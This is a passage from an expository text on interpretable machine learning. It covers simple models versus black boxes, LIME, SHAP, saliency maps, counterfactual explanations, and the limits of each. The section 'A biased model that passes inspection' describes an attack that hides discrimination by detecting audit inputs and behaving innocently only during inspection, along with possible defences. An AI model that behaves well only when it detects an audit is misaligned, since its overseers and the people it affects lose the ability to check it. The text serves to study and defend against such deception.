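Suppose a model predicts the wrong outcome for 10% of borrowers, and chance then reverses each outcome with probability 20%. The model is now wrong for 26% of them (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). Its measured error also becomes less reliable, because the variance per record, which is p(1 − p) for a model with error rate p, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. On 1,000 records, the measured error now typically differs from the true error by 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.9.

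This makes it harder to tell a good model from one that scores well by chance. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training records and then do worse on new borrowers. An analyst who tests models on records kept out of training will notice this and restrict the search to simpler models, such as trees with fewer splits. Semenova and colleagues found on 19 datasets that a larger fraction of the models in a simpler class come close to the best in that class, and they proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions. The analyst can then often find an even simpler model that does as well.

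Rudin still holds this view. In an interview with Scallan (*On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, 2026), she says data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complex models.

However, more data can compensate for noise. With 100,000 records, the measured error in the example would typically be off by only 0.14 points. A national lender with millions of records might detect real patterns that a local bank couldn't distinguish from chance, and a complex model could then be more accurate than a simple one. The argument from noise is strongest when there are few records relative to the amount of noise. A bank would have to look at its own data to know whether the argument applies to its loans.

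### A short rule list against COMPAS

The best-known test of a simple model concerns reoffending. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared the COMPAS risk score with rule lists short enough to memorise. They had records of 6,907 people who received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would face a new charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

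share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so CORELS adds a rule only if the rule removes at least half a percentage point of error, or about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. It can't try every list, because there are far too many. Instead it builds lists one rule at a time and works out the lowest error that any continuation of a partial list could have. If that is no better than the best list so far, it discards the partial list and all its continuations. This lets it prove that the final list is the best of its kind for the training data. A typical result was:

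- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Across ten test sets, such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time (counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge). Neither figure is impressive, because about 46% of the people faced a new charge, so always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time.

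COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and it may not be very complex, so the comparison does not test the first premise directly. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report that COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items, but that its documentation describes the final score as a weighted sum of age and a few subtotals. The rule list's success shows that a long, secret questionnaire added no accuracy here. The lists also matched random forests on these data, according to Angelino and colleagues, which is better evidence about complexity.

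Because the company keeps the COMPAS formula secret, only it can confirm whether the documented version is correct. If the score were a plain weighted sum, the lowest scores at each age should fall along a straight line. Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted them and found that the general score seemed to fall by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. Journalists at ProPublica had assumed a straight line when they concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal history. If the relationship is curved, that conclusion no longer follows.

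Simple models can also have an accuracy advantage in daily use because they have fewer inputs that can be entered wrongly. Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. The rule list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so about 3% of its forms would contain one.

### How additive models work

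A rule list is too crude for many problems, and a points table assumes that every extra $1,000 of income matters equally. A *generalised additive model* drops that assumption but keeps the adding up. For the loan applicant, it would be

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(time in job) + f₃(debt) + f₄(missed payments)

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data. The points table is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With curves, the first $10,000 of debt might cost an applicant almost nothing and the next $10,000 a great deal. A loan officer can print the four curves, read one number off each for a given applicant, and add them up. One popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves through a long series of small corrections, each adjusting one feature's curve to reduce the remaining error.

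A purely additive model can't represent interactions between features. Whatever curves it uses, it can't reproduce the nine-parameter network described earlier. If switching on either input alone adds 1 to the score, switching on both has to add 2, but the right answer is 0. Designers can add a term for a pair of features and display it as a coloured grid, but a model with hundreds of grids is no longer easy to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like loan records), particularly for small datasets. It adds that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on such data, so boosted trees are the main benchmark for an interpretable model.

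In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This modest claim means that an interpretable model is not necessarily less accurate, although a black box could still be more accurate on some datasets.

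*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a larger benchmark from January 2026, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets but included no black boxes. The choice of method mattered more for predicting a number than for predicting a yes or no. For numbers, explainable boosting machines did best, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models came near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. So there can be a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy even among interpretable models. A bank predicting how much money it will lose on a loan may need an explainable boosting machine or a formula, but one predicting only whether the borrower will default may do just as well with a small tree.

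In the same benchmark, a method that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method, with similar accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train. A bank that trains a model a few times a year could easily accept the longer training time to get a more readable model.

### Images, language and games

These results come from tables, whose columns already mean something to people. In a photograph, the features are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. If a bird moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes but the correct label doesn't, so a weighted sum or a short list of rules about individual pixels won't work. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that sparsity, or using only a few features, makes no sense for pixels.

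Rudin's alternative is to build the explanation into the network. Chen, Li and colleagues designed a bird-recognition network with an extra layer of prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. A person can see which parts matched which prototypes and how much each match counted. According to Rudin, such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that many techniques make vision networks substantially more interpretable with no loss of accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks.

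Prototypes make only part of the network interpretable, though. The final sum is as easy to read as a points table, but the network still computes each similarity through many layers, which are too complex to follow. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, but not whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting.

The argument from noise also gives little reason to expect simple models for image recognition, Go or language. People usually agree about whether a photograph shows a sparrow, so chance affects those labels less than it affects records of who repaid a loan. Go involves no chance, because the rules determine who would win from any position with perfect play. These tasks also depend mainly on interactions between inputs, since the value of a stone depends on the stones around it and the meaning of a word depends on the rest of the sentence.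 The strongest systems for all three kinds of task are large neural networks.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* responds to a familiar dilemma in which a patient must choose between an accurate but opaque surgical robot and a less accurate human surgeon. It calls the choice moot "once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon", but until then the patient still has to choose. The success of interpretable models on loan records is a reason to try building such a robot, though it is very weak evidence that the attempt will work.

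### Whether people can follow simple models

The second premise seems obvious, so researchers tested it less often than the first. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used two to five made-up features with names like "a" and "b", so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants first worked out a model's output for one input, following step-by-step instructions for the arithmetic, and then said what the output would be if one feature changed slightly, without space to redo the calculation. The results below cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

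| Model | Calculated the output correctly | Correct after a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did best with trees and worst with networks, which supports the premise. On the second question about networks, they did no better than chance, and some took more than half an hour to work through a network. The researchers also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model. People made more mistakes with trees as this number rose, but there was no clear trend with the other two models.

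The scores for simple models are still surprisingly low. If everyone who couldn't work out the logistic regression had guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% of people worked it out. For the tree, the figure would be about 54%. The participants had at least a high school education, and the models had no more than five features. An applicant reading the bank's points table might do better, because "debt" is easier to think about than "b", but the bank shouldn't assume that she can follow the table just because it is short.

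People do not always make more mistakes when rules are more complex. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments by Isaac Lage and others, each with 150 people, that used sets of rules of varying complexity. People took longer with the more complex rules, but their accuracy did not clearly fall.

Seeing how a model works can even be a disadvantage. In a study published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's calculations were better at predicting its output, especially when it used few features. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues tested models in two areas of public policy and found that people could understand black boxes just as well as interpretable models, partly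 because extra information confused them.

These studies may disagree partly because their tasks differ. Calculating a model's output tests whether people can follow instructions. To notice a mistake, they have to compare the model with what they know about apartments, and a page of arithmetic may distract them. A loan officer who is supposed to catch bad refusals needs the second skill more.

As with the settling sets described earlier, a long model can still give a short reason for one decision. Rudin's example is a model that refuses a loan if any one of perhaps hundreds of conditions holds, such as a recent late payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to her, but a regulator checking the whole model would have to read every condition.

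### The trade-off that remains

For noisy tabular data, the main drawback of interpretable models is the effort of building them, which Rudin concedes is greater than for black boxes. Developers have to decide what would make the model understandable in that field, prepare meaningful features and solve a harder search problem, and many organisations have no staff trained to do this.

The effort of building simple models can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century and included barely readable repair tickets. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But Rudin told Scallan that her first black box recommended repairs that made no sense, and that she made progress when she showed the engineers simple models. The engineers could see what was wrong with the models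 and the data, and after the corrections the simple models were much more accurate than the black boxes had been. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because everyone has to use the same data from start to finish.

Simple models are more likely to be meaningfully less accurate when a table has many clean records and its features interact strongly. For images, language and games, people still have to choose between the most accurate models and models they can follow completely, though partial measures such as prototypes may reduce accuracy only slightly.

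Nobody can tell from the subject matter alone how much accuracy a particular bank would lose. Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under the weaker rule, the bank would have to fit a small tree and an additive model to its own records and publish the results beside the network's. If the network were one percentage point more accurate, it would make about 1,000 fewer mistakes per 100,000 applicants, and the bank would have to argue that this was worth leaving every applicant without a reason they could check.

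## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

A bank that keeps its network can still try to explain each decision afterwards. Most post-hoc methods don't require anyone to understand the network's 10,701 parameters. A computer changes the input, records how the output changes, and reports the pattern in a form people can read. Four common methods suit different questions.

| Method | Question | Access needed |
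|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate (LIME) | Which features raise or lower the score most among applicants like this one? | The output for any input |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much does each feature contribute to the gap between this score and a typical one? | The output for any input, and a sample of other applicants |
| Saliency map | Which pixels affect the output most when they change slightly? | The network's weights |
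| Counterfactual explanation | What small change would alter the decision? | The output for any input (the weights make the search faster) |

### A simple model of nearby applicants

LIME approximates a complex model with a simple one that only has to be right for inputs close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For the loan applicant, it could work like this:

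1. The computer invents a few thousand applicants by randomly changing her income, debt, time in job and missed payments.
2. It runs the bank's network on all of them and records the scores.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Someone at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and someone twice as far away gets 0.02.
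4. It fits a weighted sum of a few features to the scores, with the closest applicants counting most.

In symbols, the computer looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, z ranges over the invented applicants, π(z) is the weight of applicant z, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g.

Suppose the result is 0.81 + 0.003 for each extra $1,000 of income − 0.015 for each extra $1,000 of debt. The bank could tell the applicant that, dollar for dollar, her debt matters five times as much as her income. The formula also predicts that she would reach the pass mark of 0.90 by paying off $6,000 of debt. That prediction could be wrong if such a large change takes her outside the neighbourhood in which the formula fits.

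Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The computer can at least measure and report how well the formula fits the invented applicants. Because the computer invents those applicants at random, a second run can also give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such sources of uncertainty.

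Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on small decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any input, so that they could check its explanations against the features each model really used. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those features. The result is encouraging, though models that simple hardly need LIME. In another test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. LIME can therefore help developers find a gross error, which is easier than giving every applicant an accurate reason.

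### Dividing up the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a model's output among its features and named the method SHAP.

Suppose a second bank's network uses only income and credit history, and gives the applicant 90 points out of 100. SHAP estimates what the score would be without each feature. A network usually can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people and averages the resulting scores.

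| Features known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Income only | 50 |
| Credit history only | 30 |
| Both | 90 |

If we add income first, it raises the score by 30 points (from 20 to 50), and credit history then adds 40. If we add credit history first, it adds 10 points, and income then adds 60. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages the two. Income gets (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 and credit history gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25. Together they make up the 70 points between 20 and 90.

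For M features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is 1/2. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so in practice the computer estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME also produces Shapley values if the computer uses a particular weighting of the invented inputs.

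They also proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The shares and the starting score add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. These are reasonable conditions for dividing up a score, but they don't guarantee that the shares contain everything the applicant wants to know.

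In particular, the shares don't show whether features interact. Income alone adds 30 points and credit history alone adds 10, so the remaining 30 points appear only when she has both. SHAP splits these equally between the two features. Another network might give a score of 20 to people with neither feature, 65 to those with income alone, 45 to those with credit history alone and 90 to those with both. The features don't interact in this network, but the shares are still 45 and 25. If the pass mark were 60, an applicant with only the income would get the loan from the second network but not from the first.

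The shares also depend on the baseline, the person or group the computer compares the applicant with. Suppose the baseline is someone with an equally good credit history but a low income. The starting score is now 30, credit history gets nothing because it is the same for both people, and income gets 60.

Changing the baseline can also change the sign of a share. Lundberg and Lee show that for a weighted sum like the first bank's points table, a feature's share is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average. If applicants earn $40,000 on average, the applicant's $30,000 counts for −10 points. If the bank compares her only with refused applicants, who might earn $25,000 on average, the same income counts for +5. Both figures are right, so an explanation that omits the baseline is incomplete.

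### Gradients and images

Saliency maps use a gradient that measures how the output changes with each part of the input, whereas the gradient used in training measures how the loss changes with each parameter. Suppose the bank also has a network that scores photographs of identity cards for signs of forgery. A computer can calculate how quickly the score rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter, then display the pixels for which it changes fastest as bright spots. The calculation works backwards through the network's layers, so it requires the weights.

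The gradient only describes very small changes. Suppose the first bank's points table gave no extra points for income above $50,000. For someone who earns $60,000, the gradient for income would be zero, even though her income earned her 50 points.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplying the average by the distance between them. On the path from $0 to $60,000, the gradient is 1 point per $1,000 for the first five sixths and 0 after that, so income gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 points. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of an image to make the map less speckled.

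A map of important pixels can still leave out most of what people want to know, because it may show where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky, where the map of evidence for "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin accepts that saliency maps can help people see which parts of an image a network ignores. But a gradient of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores a pixel, for the same reason as with the $60,000 income.

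### A small change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected loan applicant what would have to be different for her to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly with European data protection law in mind. In their example, a bank tells someone who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

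To find such a statement, a computer keeps the network fixed and looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the network, y′ is the score needed, x is the real applicant and d is the distance between the two. The computer raises λ until the score of x′ is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues use the same kind of program that trains networks, starting from several random points. Such a search may miss the very smallest change, which is NP-complete to find for networks, as Barceló and colleagues showed. But anyone can check the change it does find by running the network once.

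The advice depends on how distance is measured. On the first bank's points table, the applicant would get the loan with $4,000 more income, $4,000 less debt or another year in her job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical deviation from its median. If the typical deviation is $10,000 for income, $4,000 for debt and two years for time in job, the three changes have distances of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5. The bank would then tell her about income, because that change has the smallest distance, though she might find it much easier to pay off the debt. Wachter and colleagues therefore often prefer several counterfactuals to one.

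A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a model's inputs that would produce a different output. In one test, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. When the size of a change was measured without allowing for the features' different scales, the explanation for one student raised a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible. After the features were rescaled, the explanations left the grade average alone and raised the exam score. For Black students they also changed race to white, which revealed that the network used race. The explanations for white students never included race, although they came from the same network. So if a bank's explanation to a loan applicant doesn't mention her race, she can't conclude that the bank ignored it.

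A counterfactual can also be true but useless. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) studies networks that read a set of past cases together with each new one. It proves that if features can take any value and people can change at least one of them, everyone has a route to approval. But that route might require an income of a billion dollars. If all features have limits and at least one, such as age, can't change, some people may have no route.

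In images, changes too small for people to notice can flip a network's label, so the nearest counterfactual to a photograph may look identical to it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet reliable for images.

### Saliency maps from ruined networks

Most people judge a saliency map by whether it highlights sensible parts of the picture, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed to be a poor test, and explained why, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained image-recognition network with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, until the network had lost everything it had learned. An explanation of what the network learned should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

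The maps from the plain gradient changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last image-filtering layer. But the maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, hardly changed. Maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had become random.

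In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training or a network. A doctor might find such a map convincing because it outlines the organ, even if the network was responding to something else.

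The results are less damaging for some methods than the maps' appearance suggests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that numerical comparisons sometimes distinguished trained from randomised networks even when their maps looked alike. With Integrated Gradients, for instance, randomising only the top layers destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values but left the outline intact. A computer could use that information even if a person would miss it.

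Newer designs can also pass the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network built so that people can trace its output to patches of the picture, and the network's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that passing is only a minimum requirement. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the map describes the network correctly.

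### A biased model that passes inspection

LIME and SHAP rely on invented inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminate against real people but behave innocently during an inspection. The models have three parts:

- a biased model that decides only by race or gender
- a harmless model that decides by something else
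- a detector that tells real records from invented ones, and sends real ones to the biased model and invented ones to the harmless model

Slack and colleagues trained the detector on real records mixed with randomly altered copies. It works because the changes produce records of unlikely people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

One of their datasets described 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used gender alone, and the harmless one used loan payments as a share of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 91% of the applicants in the test set. The attack on LIME succeeded every time on records of defendants with COMPAS scores, where the biased model used only race. In one example, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0.

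SHAP was harder to fool. The attack stopped gender from ranking first for 85% of the loan applicants, but the combined model then agreed with the biased model for only 80% of them, so the developer had to give up some of the discrimination. SHAP's shares must also add up to the full gap in the score, which tends to spread credit over several features and makes it harder to hide one completely. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor could make the attack harder by not announcing the method in advance. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

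The experiment concerns a developer who wants to deceive, so a bank's engineers can still use LIME to look for mistakes in their own model. But a regulator can't treat a clean explanation as proof of fairness, and would do better to compare the bank's actual decisions. If the model decided by gender alone, a simple count would show that every man got one answer and every woman the other. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

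### Different methods, different answers

Explanation methods often disagree even when nobody is cheating. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

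Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed about which regions mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate single pixels, was 0.001. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. The researchers also asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

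Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. It occurs even with the first bank's points table, which isn't opaque.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Gradient (points per unit) | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Debt ($1,000s) | 12 | −1 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −10 | −10 |

The gradient ranks missed payments first and income joint last. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's values ranks income first and missed payments third. Both columns describe the table correctly, but the first shows how one more unit of each feature would change the score, while the second shows how many points each feature contributed. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on the COMPAS data. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed with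 Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly.

When two methods are meant to measure the same thing and conflict, at least one must be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) recommends treating explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and offers a way to train networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. But agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is faithful to the model, since both could make the same error.

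Retraining can also cause disagreement. Suppose the bank's records include both income and income tax, which rise and fall together. One network might rely mainly on income and another, equally accurate, mainly on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one network and tax first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

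A ranking can still be faithful to one particular network. But a bank that retrains its network every year could give two identical applicants different reasons, both accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing this instability.

### Predicting what a change would do

The loan applicant probably wants an explanation that helps her predict what would happen if she earned more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be useless for this.

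Their theorem covers any method with two properties. The shares must add up to the gap between the model's output and the baseline, and when features don't interact, each feature's share must be what it would get on its own. Suppose someone uses only the share for income to judge whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Let A be the person's lowest chance of being right across all the models in which the score rises, and B the lowest chance across all those in which it falls. For flexible models such as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

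A + B ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives A = B = 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

A model that uses only income shows why. Income's share must be the applicant's score minus the average score in the comparison group, say 50 − 30 = +20. If we kept the scores of people who earn about $30,000, as the applicant does, and changed the scores of people who earn far more or far less, the average could take any value, and so could the share. The share could also stay at +20 whether the score rises or falls with income around $30,000.

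A share of zero can be just as misleading. The nine-parameter network described earlier outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0 for both, the first input we add raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input's share is zero, yet changing either one would flip the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the overall results, which doesn't follow in general.

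The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could identify both the direction of a feature's effect and whether the feature mattered. They found the right answers by running each network on 20 slightly altered copies of every example. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result may matter less than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually use a saliency map to find a region.

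The results leave room for narrower uses. SHAP still correctly divides up the gap between a score and its baseline, as designed. All the methods are correct for linear models, and the gradient is correct for small enough changes. Another option is to credit groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when features are correlated, this can succeed where crediting single features fails, even for very simple functions. In the Shapley example, the second bank could reveal the interaction by reporting 30 points for income, 10 for credit history and 30 for having both. With many features, though, there would be too many groups to list.

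Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about the model and then running it repeatedly to get the answer. The bank could run its network with incomes from $20,000 to $40,000 in steps of $1,000, which takes 21 runs, and show the applicant the resulting curve. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output doesn't change too abruptly.

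### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin's more basic objection to explaining black boxes is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the same as the original, and nobody would need the original. If it differs from the model 10% of the time, people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

The argument works against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. If a points table gave every applicant the same decision as the bank's network, the bank should use the table instead. If the table disagreed with the network about one applicant in ten, the bank would give some people reasons that don't account for their refusal.

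A model that matches another model's outputs may still not show how the other produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model might reproduce most of those predictions by using race. A defendant who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first had used his race. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

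Like Rao's theorem, though, the dilemma doesn't apply to explanations that cover only part of what a model does. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with $6,000 less debt, it can check this by running the network once, so it needn't worry that the statement is among the wrong 10%. The statement couldn't replace the network, because it doesn't give decisions for other applicants.

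LIME can be part of the same approach. Mittelstadt argues in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that approximate models are best seen as tools for deriving explanatory statements, and that a local approximation is accurate only for one "slice" of the original. The bank could use LIME to find that debt seems to matter, run the network again with a lower debt figure, and tell the applicant only what that run confirmed.

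A partial explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave out what a regulator most needs to know. If a bank's network required women to earn $10,000 more than men, the bank could truthfully tell a woman that $4,000 more income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a man with her finances would already have it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) presents a method for giving people faithful explanations while revealing as little of the model as possible, so that they can't work out the rest. This may be reasonable for a bank worried about fraud, but it could also hide a discriminatory rule from a regulator.

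A regulator can get around this by choosing which applications to run through the network. If gender is one of the network's inputs, running the woman's application again as a man's would expose the rule in her case. To check that no possible applicant would be treated this way, the regulator would have to try every combination of the other features. With 200 levels of income, 100 of debt, 40 of time in job and 10 of missed payments, there are 8 million combinations, which a computer could work through quickly. With the 23 features in the FICO records and only ten values for each, there would be 10²³ combinations.

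## Explaining a model from its internal workings

A regulator who can't run a network on every combination of inputs could instead study the calculations inside it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of these calculations to explain a network's behaviour. Much of this research concerns large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Like the bank's network, these models contain layers of neurons, which process each position in the text separately. They also contain attention layers, which carry information between positions. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called *activations*. Anyone with the weights can print out the activations, but they aren't labelled with what they represent.

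### Why a neuron rarely stands for one concept

Finding out what each neuron responds to is an obvious first step, but it often fails because a typical neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

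Suppose a network with only two neurons must represent three concepts, and each concept is given a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across both neurons.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and 0 for the others, which is correct. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the network detects the right concepts, but at half strength. If all three are present, their patterns cancel out and every reading is 0.

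Superposition therefore saves neurons as long as few concepts occur together. This is usually true of language, since any one sentence involves a tiny fraction of the things people write about. A network with thousands of neurons also has room for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with each other. But superposition makes the network harder to interpret. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so its activity alone doesn't show which of them are present, and researchers have to look for directions instead of neurons.

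### Probes and interventions

The simplest way to find a direction is a *linear probe*. Suppose an engineer suspects that the bank's network represents "living beyond her means" somewhere in its second layer. The engineer labels a few thousand past applicants by whether they were living beyond their means, runs the network on each, records the layer's 100 activations, h, and fits

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

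Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label applies. This is logistic regression with activations as its inputs. If it also predicts the label accurately for applicants outside the training data, the activations contain information about the concept, and w gives a direction for that concept in activation space.

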